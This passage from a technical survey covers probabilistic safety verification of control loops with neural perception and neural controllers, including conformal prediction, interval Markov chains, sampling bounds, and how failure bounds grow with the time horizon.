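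These intervals cover only the average rate in a bin. To cover the rate at every distance in the bin, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic curve to all the data and widen each interval, on both sides, by the amount the curve changes across the bin. In one experiment, they simulate a detector whose detection probability at $d$ metres is $1/(1+e^{0.1(d-35)})$. This probability falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres, so a bin covering that range gets an interval from about 0.25 to 0.75 even with unlimited data. Narrower bins need less widening but contain fewer images.

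The guarantee assumes that the true rate varies across a bin by no more than the fitted curve allows. Cleaveland and colleagues say this assumption largely held in their case studies, but they leave its theoretical analysis to future work.

They also tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11. They used 181,000 images from 500 constant-speed approaches as data. In 500 separate braking runs, the car crashed 330 times, which puts the collision probability between 0.62 and 0.70. The full method's probability range contained this interval at every bin width tested. Without the widening, the range contained it only for small bins, and a model built from point estimates never did.

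This is the only one of these studies that compares a computed failure probability with a crash rate. The test is easy in one respect, because a wide probability range for a common event is likely to contain the true value. The intervals also treat the images as independent draws, but each run supplied about 360 images, and neighbouring frames look almost the same. The effective sample size may be much closer to the number of runs, about 500, than to the 181,000 images.

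### When bad frames come together

All of these Markov models draw a new perception error at every step, given the current state, but sun glare persists from one step to the next. Suppose glare spoils every frame in one run out of ten and none in the others. Photographs taken at random times from each position would still show 10% bad frames and give the same confusion matrix, but the failure probability over ten steps would be 0.1 instead of 0.0007.

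| How the 10% of bad frames occur | Failure probability over ten steps |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.0007 |
| In bursts of two frames on average | 0.052 |
| In the whole run or not at all | 0.1 |
| In the worst possible pattern | between 0.2 and 0.25 |

The last row follows from Markov's inequality. A run has one bad frame on average and fails only if it has at least four, so at most a quarter of runs can fail. If glare occurs during frames 1 to 4 in a tenth of runs and during frames 5 to 8 in another tenth, the failure probability is already 0.2.

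Dependence between frames also invalidates the confidence interval. If the 100 images came from ten runs of ten frames each, and all ten bad frames came from one run, the evidence is one bad run in ten. The 95% interval for the rate of bad runs is then 0.0025 to 0.45.

TaxiNet's errors vary with lighting. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split its images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91% on the bright images and 54% on the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, TaxiNet estimated "heading left" for 621 dark images and the correct heading for 499. For bright images, the counts were 44 and 964.

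They then computed the probability that an aircraft leaves the safe range within 40 steps when its probability of starting centred and straight is at least 0.9.

| Lighting | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Redrawn at every step | 0.307 |

The last row is in effect the earlier study's single confusion matrix. If the two sets together make up the original 11,108 images, their accuracies imply that about 43% were bright. If lighting stayed constant during each run and 43% of runs were bright, the failure probability would be at most $0.43 \times 0.030 + 0.57 \times 0.551 = 0.33$, hardly more than the pooled 0.307. Assuming independent errors barely distorts the average here because TaxiNet does so badly in the dark that failure doesn't require an unlikely series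 of errors. The assumption distorts the result much more in the running example, where failure requires at least four errors. The pooled figure is still misleading for anyone deciding when to taxi, since it is ten times too high in daylight and far too low at night.

### Putting memory in the model

One remedy is to add the cause of the errors to the state. For the bursts in the running example, the state only needs to include whether the last frame was bad. The next frame is then bad with probability 0.5 after a bad frame and 0.056 after a good one. Estimating these two probabilities requires video rather than separate photographs. The larger chain gives the correct 0.052.

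An interval model can also cover dependence between errors without storing past errors, because its adversary can change the probabilities at every step. The interval must then contain the error rate after every possible history. Here it runs from 0.056 to 0.5, and the bound rises to 0.34. The intervals computed from 100 or 1,000 independent images don't contain 0.5, so they don't protect against bursts of errors.

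Watson and colleagues use lighting as the memory and let it change only every 20 steps. For an unknown sequence of conditions, they look for a set of starting distributions with two properties. From any distribution in the set, each 20-step block fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ under every condition, and the surviving aircraft again have a distribution in the set. It follows that

$$P(\text{failure within } k \text{ blocks}) \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^k,$$

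in whatever order the conditions occur. For TaxiNet in bright light they prove this with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which gives 0.096 for ten blocks. With bright and dark in any order they need $\varepsilon = 0.306$, and the bound for ten blocks is 0.97. Errors within a block still have to be independent given the lighting and the state, so a dirty lens or a confusing patch of paint would need its own condition.

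### Bounding the error over a whole run

Waite and colleagues avoid modelling how errors follow one another. They divide the state space into regions and record the largest estimation error that each run has in each region. Conformal prediction turns these values into a bound $\eta_i$ for region $i$, which a new run respects throughout that region with probability at least $1-\alpha_i$. If the $\alpha_i$ add up to $\alpha$, the union bound gives

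$$P\big(\|v(t)\| \le \eta(x(t)) \text{ for all } t \le T\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $v(t)$ is the estimation error and $\eta(x)$ is the bound for the region containing $x$. Worst-case reachability analysis with these error bounds then produces sets that contain the whole path with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A run counts as one data point, so the errors within it can depend on each other in any way.

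Their test system is the mountain car, with a network that estimates position from an image and a controller that receives the exact velocity. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps with blurred images and set the confidence level at 95%. They used 500 of these runs to choose the regions and 1,500 to compute the bounds. With seven regions, $\eta_i$ is the tenth-largest of the 1,500 errors in a region. The widest computed set measured 0.115, compared with 0.225 when the error bounds varied with time instead of position.

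*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends this to regions in several dimensions and lets the $\alpha_i$ differ. On the mountain car, the widths of the sets over all steps added up to 4.36, against 5.51 for the best time-based bounds. The computation took 256 hours instead of 48, because a set that straddles two regions has to be split and followed separately. Letting the $\alpha_i$ differ had little effect. In 2,000 held-out runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2% of the time. This tests the error bounds but does not measure how often the car would fail.

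In the running example, a single error bound for all states would have to exclude bad frames altogether. If bad frames are independent, 65% of ten-step runs contain at least one, so the bound on failure could be no lower than 0.65. With regions, we can allow any error in the first three bins and exclude bad frames only in $[1.5, 2)$. A run breaks that condition exactly when it fails, so the bound can stay close to the true risk whether bad frames are independent or persistent. However, $N$ runs can't certify a risk below $1/(N+1)$, so a bound near 0.0007 requires about 1,400 runs.

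### Errors chosen by an adversary

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) allow any error signal within a fixed bound, so they need no probabilities for the errors. For each starting state, they compute how close to failure the worst such signal can bring the system. If the controller is a neural network, a verification tool first computes a set containing every control input the network could produce under these errors.

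For the running example without gusts, the calculation takes one line. If the estimate is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest next state from any $x \le \varepsilon$ is

$$x + u(x-\varepsilon) = \varepsilon + f(x-\varepsilon) \le \varepsilon,$$

because $f$ never turns a negative number into a positive one. The same holds on the left. The state therefore never gets further from the target than $\varepsilon$, and any errors below 2 are harmless in whatever order they come. A bad frame in the last bin is an error of more than 2.5, which is why it can cause a failure.

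The answer for a given $\varepsilon$ is yes or no. Computing a failure probability also requires the probability that at least one error in the run exceeds $\varepsilon$, which must be estimated from data on whole runs.

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-Based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) likewise replaces perception with sets of possible estimates, using piecewise-linear functions of the state. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that these sets are correct only with some probability, and that this does not establish a probability that the whole system is safe.

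### Images unlike the data

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis requires a fixed distribution of images, and the result is sensitive to changes in that distribution. If glare becomes twice as common in the running example, so that $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the failure probability with independent frames rises from 0.0007 to 0.0116, a factor of 16. Collecting more images under the old conditions only narrows the interval around a rate that no longer applies.

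The experiments provide little evidence about such changes. In the braking study, the obstacle was a red Toyota Prius in the same simulator. In the mountain car study, the network was trained on images with varying contrast and then run on blurred ones, but the error bounds were also computed from blurred runs. The guarantee therefore still holds after a change between training and deployment, provided that labelled runs have been recorded under the new conditions with the same controller. Waite and colleagues leave the use of runs from another controller, and the move from simulation to a real vehicle, to future work.

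Perception errors can also be caught during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from TaxiNet's last layers to flag images on which its estimate is likely to be wrong. About 82% of images pass, and heading accuracy among these is 76%, compared with 70% for all images. When an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts, at which point an aircraft on a taxiway can at least stop. The model predicts that aborts are very rare, but it again assumes that failures are independent, which would give three in a row a probability of $0.179^3$, or about 0.006. In poor light, the second and third images are likely to fail for the same reason as the first.

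## Guarantees estimated from sampled trajectories

Simulation can bound a failure probability. One runs the closed loop many times with random noise, counts the failures and computes a bound from the count that holds with a confidence the user chooses. This does not require enclosing the network's outputs or propagating a distribution.

### Counting failures

Suppose $n$ independent runs produce no failure. If the failure probability is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence limit is the $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

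$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. With $k$ failures, the limit is the $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures have probability 5%. This is the upper end of a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval.

The formula does not involve the state dimension, the network size or the closed-loop map. It also covers the whole horizon, since a run counts as failed if it is unsafe at any step. In the running example, 10,000 runs of ten steps should give about 107 failures, which would make the 95% limit 0.0126. The interval Markov chain with 40 cells gave 0.016.

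Rare failures are the weak point. To support a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, one needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})} \approx 2{,}995{,}731$$

runs without a failure. At a hundredth of a second per run, that takes a little over eight hours on one processor. With real one-minute flights, it would take 5.7 years in the air.

The controller also has to be much safer than claimed to be likely to pass. If its failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million runs without a failure. To pass with probability 95%, it needs a failure rate of about one in 58 million. The tester has to fix $n$ in advance, because adding runs after a failure until the limit looks good enough would invalidate the confidence level. A test of the same claim that allows one failure needs 4.74 million runs.

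Higher confidence requires relatively few additional runs. Reducing the chance of a wrong bound from 5% to one in a billion takes 20.7 million runs, about seven times as many. In the running example with 107 failures, the same reduction raises the limit only from 0.0126 to 0.018.

### Conformal reachable sets

A failure count applies to one unsafe set. If the obstacles may move later, it is more useful to have a set that contains most future runs. Conformal prediction can provide one, as it did for perception errors. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, proceed as follows:

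1. Simulate training runs and fit a *surrogate*, a collection of small ReLU networks that predict the state at each time step from the initial state.
2. Compute a set containing every state the surrogate can reach from the initial set, using star sets.
3. Simulate new runs and compare them with the surrogate's predictions. Give each run one score, which is its largest scaled error over all coordinates and time steps.
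4. Sort the scores and pick a high quantile $q$.
5. Enlarge the surrogate's reachable set at each step by all errors with a score of at most $q$.

If the new run comes from the same distribution as the $n$ calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. The score is therefore at most the quantile, the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest calibration score, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A run whose score is at most the quantile stays inside the enlarged sets at every step, so no union bound over time is needed. A poor surrogate makes the sets larger but does not invalidate them.

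Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the errors vary most. When errors in different coordinates are correlated, as they often are, a box aligned with these directions is smaller than one aligned with the coordinate axes.

| System | State variables | Time steps | Coverage | Training runs | Calibration runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, hovering | 12 | 100 | 99.99% | 42,000 | 20,000 |
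| Quadcopter, sequence of goals | 12 | 4,501 | 99.99% | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Powertrain | 27 | 4,000 | 95% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The process noise is Gaussian in all three systems. The coverage figures are the guaranteed levels, not measured frequencies. A grid is infeasible for systems of this size, but each surrogate network took only about 40 seconds to train, and computing the enlargement took at most two and a half minutes.

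In the running example, the natural surrogate predicts that the state stays at 0. The score of a run is then its largest $|x(t)|$, and the enlarged set is $[-q, q]$. At 95% coverage, the set should fit inside the safe region, which bounds the failure probability by 0.05. At 99.9%, the set should extend past 2, because more than 0.1% of runs fail. Counting failures in the same runs gives a tighter bound, since the user does not have to choose the coverage in advance.

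### Coverage and confidence

*Coverage* is the probability that a new run stays inside the computed sets. It depends on the calibration runs, which are random. *Confidence* is the probability of drawing calibration runs for which the coverage is at least as high as claimed.

The rank argument averages over the calibration runs as well as the new one, so it does not separate the two. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate that with 100 calibration runs and a target of 95%, the sets have less than 95% coverage in 43.6% of draws, even though the average meets the target.

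The remedy is to pick a higher score. The ordinary rule picks the fifth largest of 100. If we take the second largest, coverage falls below 95% only when at most one of the 100 scores lies above the true 95% quantile, which has probability

$$0.95^{100} + 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} = 0.037.$$

The claim is now 95% coverage with 96.3% confidence, a two-part guarantee usually called "PAC", for *probably approximately correct*. Huang and colleagues repeated the calibration 1,000 times on a linear system with five state variables. The coverage of the scores fell below 95% in 3.7% of repetitions with the higher threshold and in 44.2% with the ordinary one. The higher threshold made the final set 27% larger in volume, but only 3% larger with 5,000 calibration runs. By the same zero-failure calculation as before, 95% coverage with 95% confidence requires at least 59 runs, because $0.95^{59}$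 is just below 0.05.

This makes the quadcopter results look a little weaker. With 20,000 calibration runs and a target of 99.99%, the formula of Hashemi and colleagues selects the largest score. The true coverage is then below 99.99% with probability $0.9999^{20{,}000}$, or 13.5%. About 30,000 runs would reduce that probability to 5%.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares conformal prediction with counting how many test runs leave a given set. With 1,500 tests of a nonlinear oscillator and confidence $1-10^{-9}$, counting gave an average upper bound of 0.0226 on the probability of leaving the set, and conformal prediction gave 0.0280. The conformal guarantee requires an error rate chosen before seeing the data, so to use the observed count, they had to make the guarantee hold for all 1,501 possible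 counts at once. They recommend counting for a tight bound with few assumptions, and see conformal prediction as useful for correcting a poor set.

### Interval Markov models from samples

Another approach uses samples only to estimate the transition probabilities of an interval Markov chain and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao et al., 2023) does this for linear systems whose noise distribution is unknown. The controller steers every state in a cell to the same target point, and the noise moves the state off that point. The method adds each of $N$ noise samples to the target point, counts how many results land in each cell, and converts each count into an interval for the transition probability. It uses the same samples for all target points.

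Each interval may be wrong with probability $\beta$, an equal share of the permitted error, as in the braking study. The union bound allows this even though the intervals share samples. In a satellite docking problem with six state variables, the model has 339 million transitions, but many have the same probability because only the position of a cell relative to the target point matters. About 6.4 million intervals remain, so an overall confidence of 95% requires

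$$\beta = \frac{0.05}{6{,}358{,}270} = 7.86\times10^{-9}.$$

With 3,200 noise samples, the guaranteed probability of docking safely was 0.56, compared with 0.74 in simulation. In a drone problem, Badings and colleagues also tried a chain that treats the observed frequencies as exact. Its controllers did much worse in simulation than the chain predicted, while the guarantees from the interval models held.

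These intervals come from the scenario approach, a theory of optimisation with sampled constraints. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, call them "very loose" and use Clopper–Pearson intervals instead. The two formulas are identical except that the 2023 version divides $\beta$ by $N$. By a normal approximation, this division makes the 2023 intervals about a fifth wider in the satellite problem and up to twice as wide in the drone problem. *Wilson* intervals, a common alternative, are narrower still, but *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) rejects them because their true confidence can be below the stated level.

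A more serious problem is that Badings and colleagues assume a cell has zero probability if none of the 3,200 samples reaches it, although the 2023 theorem allows a probability of up to 0.0085. The adversary in the interval model therefore cannot assign any probability to transitions missing from the data, so the stated confidence does not cover rare transitions into an unsafe cell.

Including these transitions is expensive. The running example has 40 cells with 41 possible successors each, or 1,640 intervals. If none of 10,000 noise samples takes the cell $[0, 0.1]$ into the unsafe set, the upper limit for that transition is

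$$\frac{\ln(2\times1{,}640/0.05)}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0011,$$

which is sixteen times the value from the Gaussian formula. Over ten steps, limits of this size add about 0.01 to the bound, as much as the true failure probability.

Later work also drops the assumption that the dynamics are known. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) requires only observed transitions and a Lipschitz constant. The constant bounds how much the next state could differ if the system had started elsewhere in the cell under the same noise. A sample counts towards the lower limit only if all these possible next states lie in the target cell, and towards the upper limit if any of them do.

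The test system is a car with two state variables. Building a model with 144 states and 8,199 transitions took 200 million samples and 72 minutes. Each state's cell is divided into nine subcells, without which the guarantee was vacuous. Each interval has an error probability of 0.05/10,000, which gives 95% confidence for the transitions in the finished model. However, the program picks the best of 121 control inputs in each subcell by comparing intervals from the same data, and the 95% figure doesn't seem to account for the rejected intervals. Dividing the 0.05 among all 23 million candidate intervals would make them roughly 30% wider.

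*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) reduces the number of shares by estimating each coordinate of the next state separately. The number of intervals per state and action then grows with the sum of the cell counts along the axes rather than their product.

### When the distribution changes

All of these guarantees apply only to the distribution that produced the samples. Hashemi and colleagues allow for some change in the distribution by raising the quantile. If the distribution of scores in deployment differs from the simulated one by at most $\tau$ in total variation distance, calibrating for coverage $1-\alpha+\tau$ guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in deployment. For the powertrain, they set $\tau = 0.04$ to cover real noise with 20% more variance than the simulated noise. With this $\tau$, they cannot guarantee coverage above 96%, however many runs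 they simulate.

The user also has to know $\tau$. Increasing the variance of a single Gaussian variable by 20% gives a distance of 0.044, which already exceeds the 0.04 allowed for the powertrain. An allowance of 0.04 is therefore plausible only if much of the score comes from the surrogate's errors rather than from the noise.

Changing the controller can reduce coverage far more. When Huang and colleagues calibrated boxes directly on the observed states and then changed both the initial states and the control inputs, coverage fell from 97.7% to 11.3%. Their own method calibrates the error of a prediction that uses the actual inputs, and its sets contained almost every run. Those sets had six times the volume of the boxes, partly because they allow for every permitted input. A formal guarantee for a new controller also requires a bound on the fitted model's error, which they leave to future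 work.

Retraining a neural controller generally makes its calibration runs obsolete. A sound bound also needs recomputing, but this requires no new data if the plant and the noise model stay the same.

### Whether this counts as verification

One argument for calling these methods verification is that their guarantees are theorems, often with no assumption about the shape of the noise distribution. Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), whose tool *DARSY* builds interval models from a simulator and a Lipschitz constant, argue that any method based on finitely many samples needs a confidence level, which the user can set very close to 1. Sound bounds also depend on statistics, because their noise models usually come from data. Data from test flights include the effects of real gusts, but simulated runs are affected by errors in the simulator, just as proofs are affected by errors in their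 models.

Dietrich and colleagues contrast sampled sets, which can miss trajectories, with model-based reachability, which covers every trajectory the model allows. A sampled guarantee also averages over initial states. If the running example starts at a random point between −1.9 and 1.9, the average does not show that a start at 1.9 fails on the next step with probability 0.115. A barrier certificate for the same initial set would have to hold from that point too.

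Repeated testing can also produce false guarantees, which is likely when developers retrain a network until it passes. Suppose they test twenty controllers separately at 95% confidence, and all are slightly worse than the required failure rate. Each has a nearly 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Developers can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% error probability among the twenty tests, which roughly doubles the number of failure-free runs each test requires. The correction works only if they decide on the number of attempts beforehand and report them all. A sound proof remains valid however many controllers failed before it.

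## How failure bounds grow with the time horizon

A longer horizon raises a failure bound because the system has more chances to fail and the method accumulates error over more steps. In the running example, the true failure probability rises by about 0.0013 per step once the loop has run for a while. The deviation bound rises by 0.06 per step, so nearly all of its growth is error.

### Failure is certain in the end

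Suppose the safe set is bounded and the noise is Gaussian. Pick a direction in which the noise has standard deviation $\sigma > 0$, and let $D$ be the width of the safe set in that direction. To stay safe, the next state has to land in an interval of length $D$ along it. The controller can choose where the Gaussian is centred, and its best choice is the middle of the interval. Every step therefore ends in failure with probability at least

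$$p = 2\left(1-\Phi\!\Big(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\Big)\right) > 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{failure within } T) \ge 1-(1-p)^T,$$

which tends to 1 as $T$ grows.

In the example, $p$ is 0.000063, the value the first section gave for a state at 0. The ten-step failure probability is therefore at least 0.00063, and the probability of surviving falls below one half by about 11,000 steps. These bounds hold for every controller because $f$ does not appear in the formula. The example's controller fails much sooner, with half of all runs failing within roughly 520 steps. After a few steps, the distribution of the surviving states settles into a fixed shape, and about 0.13% of them then fail at each step.

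Therefore, no sound method can guarantee, with any probability above zero, that this loop stays safe forever. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) gives the same reason for why researchers usually bound the state of a stochastic system over a finite number of steps.

A lower bound on the failure probability limits how far an upper bound can be from the true value. Interval Markov chains provide a lower bound when the adversary minimises the failure probability, and barrier-like functions can also provide one if their inequalities are reversed. Earlier conditions for such functions required them to be bounded on all states reachable in one step. Under Gaussian noise, those states make up the whole space, and the only polynomials bounded there are constants. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues,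 2025) removes this requirement, so a program can search for a suitable function among ordinary polynomials.

### Which assumptions avoid it

Bounded noise is the main exception. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, consider continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and noise that can come arbitrarily close to any value in a closed and bounded set. They prove that some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe for ever if and only if the safe set contains a *robust invariant set*, which the system cannot leave under any possible noise. To certify safety for ever, one can compute such a set and then bound the probability of reaching it safely. Computing the set requires no information about the noise beyond its limits, and they use samples to bound the probability.

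The running example has a sharp threshold at a noise bound of 0.5. If the noise never exceeds 0.5, the saturated controller can cancel it, and a state that starts in $[-1.9, 1.9]$ stays there forever. If the noise can reach 0.51, there is no invariant set and the system is certain to fail eventually. Failure could still take extremely long, because climbing from 1 to 2 requires about a hundred steps over which the noise averages more than 0.5. Neither result carries over to the Gaussian loop, where the noise exceeds 0.5 in 32% of steps.

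Eventual failure is also not certain when the noise fades near an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues test their certificates on $x(t+1) = (-0.5+w(t))\,x(t)$, where $w$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the state starts at −0.9 and the safe set is $[-1,1]$. The failure probability over 50 steps is 0.232, but 0.194 of that comes from the first step. The state then tends to zero, and the noise shrinks with it.

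An unbounded safe set can also keep the probability of permanent safety above zero. Suppose $x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 + w(t)$ starts at 1, fails when $x \le 0$, and has the running example's noise. The state moves away from the failure region by 1 per step on average, and the probability that it ever fails is at most $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. Laurenti and Lahijanian's claim that additive Gaussian noise makes the probability of permanent safety zero therefore requires a bounded safe set.

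Finally, one can change the question and stop the clock when the system reaches a target, as reach-avoid certificates do.

*Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) studies the general problem through an equation for $u(x)$, the probability of staying safe forever from $x$. At unsafe states $u$ is zero, and at safe states it equals the expected value of $u$ at the next state. The function $u = 0$ always solves this equation. In the Gaussian case with a bounded safe set, it is the only bounded solution, because each step multiplies the largest value of $|u|$ by at most $1-p$. Nonzero solutions depend on *absorbing sets*, which the process never leaves after entering.

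### How the errors accumulate

For truncation, the tail mass is at most $Tp$, where $p$ is now the probability of one push outside the cut. A slightly wider cut keeps this small over longer horizons. Keeping the total at 0.001 requires a cut at 3.9 standard deviations for ten steps, 4.4 for a hundred and 4.9 for a thousand. The worst-case calculation inside the cut is more demanding.

Deviation bounds depend on the Lipschitz constant $L$. If the controller in the example halved the state everywhere ($L = 0.5$), the radius that holds for the whole horizon with probability 0.99 would grow like $\sqrt{\log T}$, from 2.25 for ten steps to 2.57 for a hundred and 2.85 for a thousand. With $L = 1$, the radius grows like $\sqrt T$, from 5.2 at ten steps to 16 at a hundred. Liu and colleagues point out that truncation becomes conservative over long periods. In a contracting loop with one state variable,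 the truncation radius also grows only like $\sqrt{\log T}$, but it is larger than the deviation radius by a factor of about $\sqrt{(1+L)/(1-L)}$, which is 1.7 for $L = 0.5$ and 4.4 for $L = 0.9$.

Total variation errors add up over time regardless of the controller. Wasserstein radii grow exponentially for $L > 1$, grow linearly for $L = 1$, and level off for $L < 1$. When the radius levels off, so does the marginal failure bound at each step, but the sum of these bounds over the horizon keeps growing. In the loop that halves everywhere, cells of width 0.1 keep the radius below 0.029. This gives a marginal failure bound of about 0.011 at every later step, compared with a true probability of 0.0005. The summed bound reaches 1 after about ninety steps and is then vacuous.

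The adversary in an interval Markov chain in effect makes the system slightly less safe. With 40 cells, the bound in the running example rises by about 0.002 per step between steps 5 and 10, while the true probability rises by 0.0013. The error is therefore roughly proportional to the risk, and the bound can never exceed 1. Older abstractions used a single number for each transition probability and added the discretisation error separately. Tkachev and Abate note that this error grows linearly with the horizon, so those methods cannot be used directly for unlimited time.

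Probabilistic star sets accumulate no approximation error, but the number of pieces grows with the horizon. In the example, it goes from 19,683 at $T = 10$ to as many as $1.7\times10^{47}$ at $T = 100$. Sampling avoids both accumulated error and growth in pieces. Each run counts as one sample regardless of its length, so a longer horizon only increases the simulation time.

### From single steps to the whole path

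The Gaussian-mixture method gives a marginal error bound at each time. If every step after the first adds an error $e$, the bound at time $t$ is $(t-1)e$, and summing over the horizon gives

$$e + 2e + \dots + (T-1)e = \frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,e.$$

The sum counts an error made at step 2 again at every later step. In the running example with cells of width 0.1, the errors add up to about 0.97 over ten steps.

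The remedy in the section on mixtures removes the unsafe mass after every step and counts it as failed, which amounts to adding a *failed* state that the system never leaves. The probability of being in that state at time $T$ is the failure probability for the whole horizon, so a single marginal bound at time $T$ is enough to bound it.

The earlier proof ran two systems side by side, but the total variation recursion itself also survives this change. Let $Q_t$ be the distribution of the system with the failed state, and $\hat Q_t$ its mixture approximation, built from cells that do not cross the boundary of the safe set. The failed state is a cell of its own. Write $K(x)$ for the distribution of the next state from $x$. As before, the triangle inequality gives

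$$\mathrm{TV}(Q_t,\hat Q_t) \le \mathrm{TV}(Q_{t-1},\hat Q_{t-1}) + \sum_k \omega_k \max_{x\in\text{cell }k}\mathrm{TV}\big(K(x),K(c_k)\big).$$

Only the second term has changed. For a safe state, $K(x)$ is the Gaussian $N(f(x),\Sigma)$ with all its unsafe mass moved to one point. Merging outcomes cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(K(x),K(c_k)\big) \le \mathrm{TV}\big(N(f(x),\Sigma),N(f(c_k),\Sigma)\big).$$

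The failed state adds no error because it never changes. Each step therefore adds no more error than the previous one, so the total is $(T-1)e$ instead of $T(T-1)e/2$.

In the example, the marginal sum becomes vacuous at $T = 11$, while the version with the failed state remains non-vacuous until about $T = 45$.

### One recursion behind barriers and Markov chains

Laurenti and Lahijanian show how barriers and interval chains both overestimate the backward recursion from the first section, which starts with $V_T$ equal to 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere.

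A barrier $B$ is at least as large as $V_T$ everywhere. Its last condition says that one backward step raises it by at most $\beta$. Adding a constant to a function adds the same constant to its expected value, so each further step adds at most another $\beta$, and

$$V_k(x) \le B(x) + (T-k)\beta.$$

At $k=0$ this is the bound $\eta + \beta T$, without any use of supermartingales.

An interval chain starts from $V_T$ itself. After each backward step, it replaces the function with one that is constant on each cell and no smaller than the true value anywhere in that cell. The chain takes a separate worst case in each cell at each step, while the barrier takes one worst case over all safe states and reuses it $T$ times. Smaller cells can therefore bring the chain as close as desired to the true probability, while a barrier with a fixed shape can remain too high however flexible that shape is.

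Laurenti and Lahijanian also bound the chain's error by $TL\delta$, where $\delta$ is the cell width and $L$ now limits how quickly transition probabilities change with the state. For a fixed error, the number of cells along each axis then grows in proportion to the horizon. The running example has $L = 0.8$, so an error of 0.001 over ten steps would require 32,000 cells. In practice about 200 should be enough, and they acknowledge that their rate is conservative. (The proof also applies $L$, which limits the change in one transition probability, to a sum over all cells. For Gaussian noise the sum is still proportional to $\delta$, so the convergence result survives with a suitable constant.)

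Chen and colleagues use the backward recursion to relax the geometric barrier condition $\mathbb{E}[B(x(t+1))] \le c\,B(x(t)) + \beta$. The usual theorem has two cases, depending on whether $c+\beta$ is at least 1. In the backward proof, the requirement on $c+\beta$ is needed only to keep the bound at 1 or more on unsafe states. At each state, the bound either always rises or always falls with the number of remaining steps, so checking the two ends of the horizon is enough. The relaxed condition gave tighter bounds on the system with fading noise for $c \le 1$, but identical bounds on a 20-step random walk.

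The geometric form can also follow the true growth law. In the running example there is a function $\psi$, positive on the safe set and zero outside it, whose expected next value is $(1-\lambda)\psi$ with $\lambda \approx 0.0013$. It is largest at the target. The barrier $B = 1 - \psi/\psi(0)$ satisfies the condition with $c = 1-\lambda$ and $\beta = \lambda$, and its bound is

$$P(\text{failure within } T) \le 1-(1-\lambda)^T.$$

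This gives about 0.125 at $T = 100$, against a true value of about 0.123, and it never exceeds 1. The best bound of the form $\eta+\beta T$ becomes vacuous at about 750 steps, when the true failure probability is 0.63. Finding $\psi$ for a large network is as hard as the original problem, but the example shows that linear growth comes from the chosen condition.

### Barriers that change with time

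A *time-varying barrier* uses a separate function $B_i$ for each number $i$ of remaining steps. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, require every $B_i$ to be non-negative, and at least 1 on the unsafe set, with

$$\mathbb{E}[B_{i-1}(x(t+1))] \le B_i(x(t)) + \beta_i$$

at safe states. The failure probability is then at most $\max B_T + \beta_1 + \dots + \beta_T$, where the maximum is over initial states. The proof is the same backward induction as above, with a different increase at each step.

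If every $B_i$ is the exact failure probability with $i$ steps left, all the $\beta_i$ are zero and the bound is exact. In the running example, the failure probability with one step left is $P(|f(x)+w| \ge 2)$. This gives a bound of 0.00006 at $T = 1$, while the best fixed barrier gives 0.0013. Varying the barrier helps most over such short horizons.

Mazouz and colleagues compare polynomial barriers on several systems. The table shows certified safety for $x(t+1) = 1.05\,x(t) + w(t)$, which starts within 0.1 of zero and must stay between −1 and 1.

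| Horizon | Fixed barrier, degree 30 | Time | Time-varying barrier | Degree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 143 s | 0.98 | 4 | 0.1 s |
| 10 | 0.87 | 144 s | 0.97 | 4 | 0.1 s |
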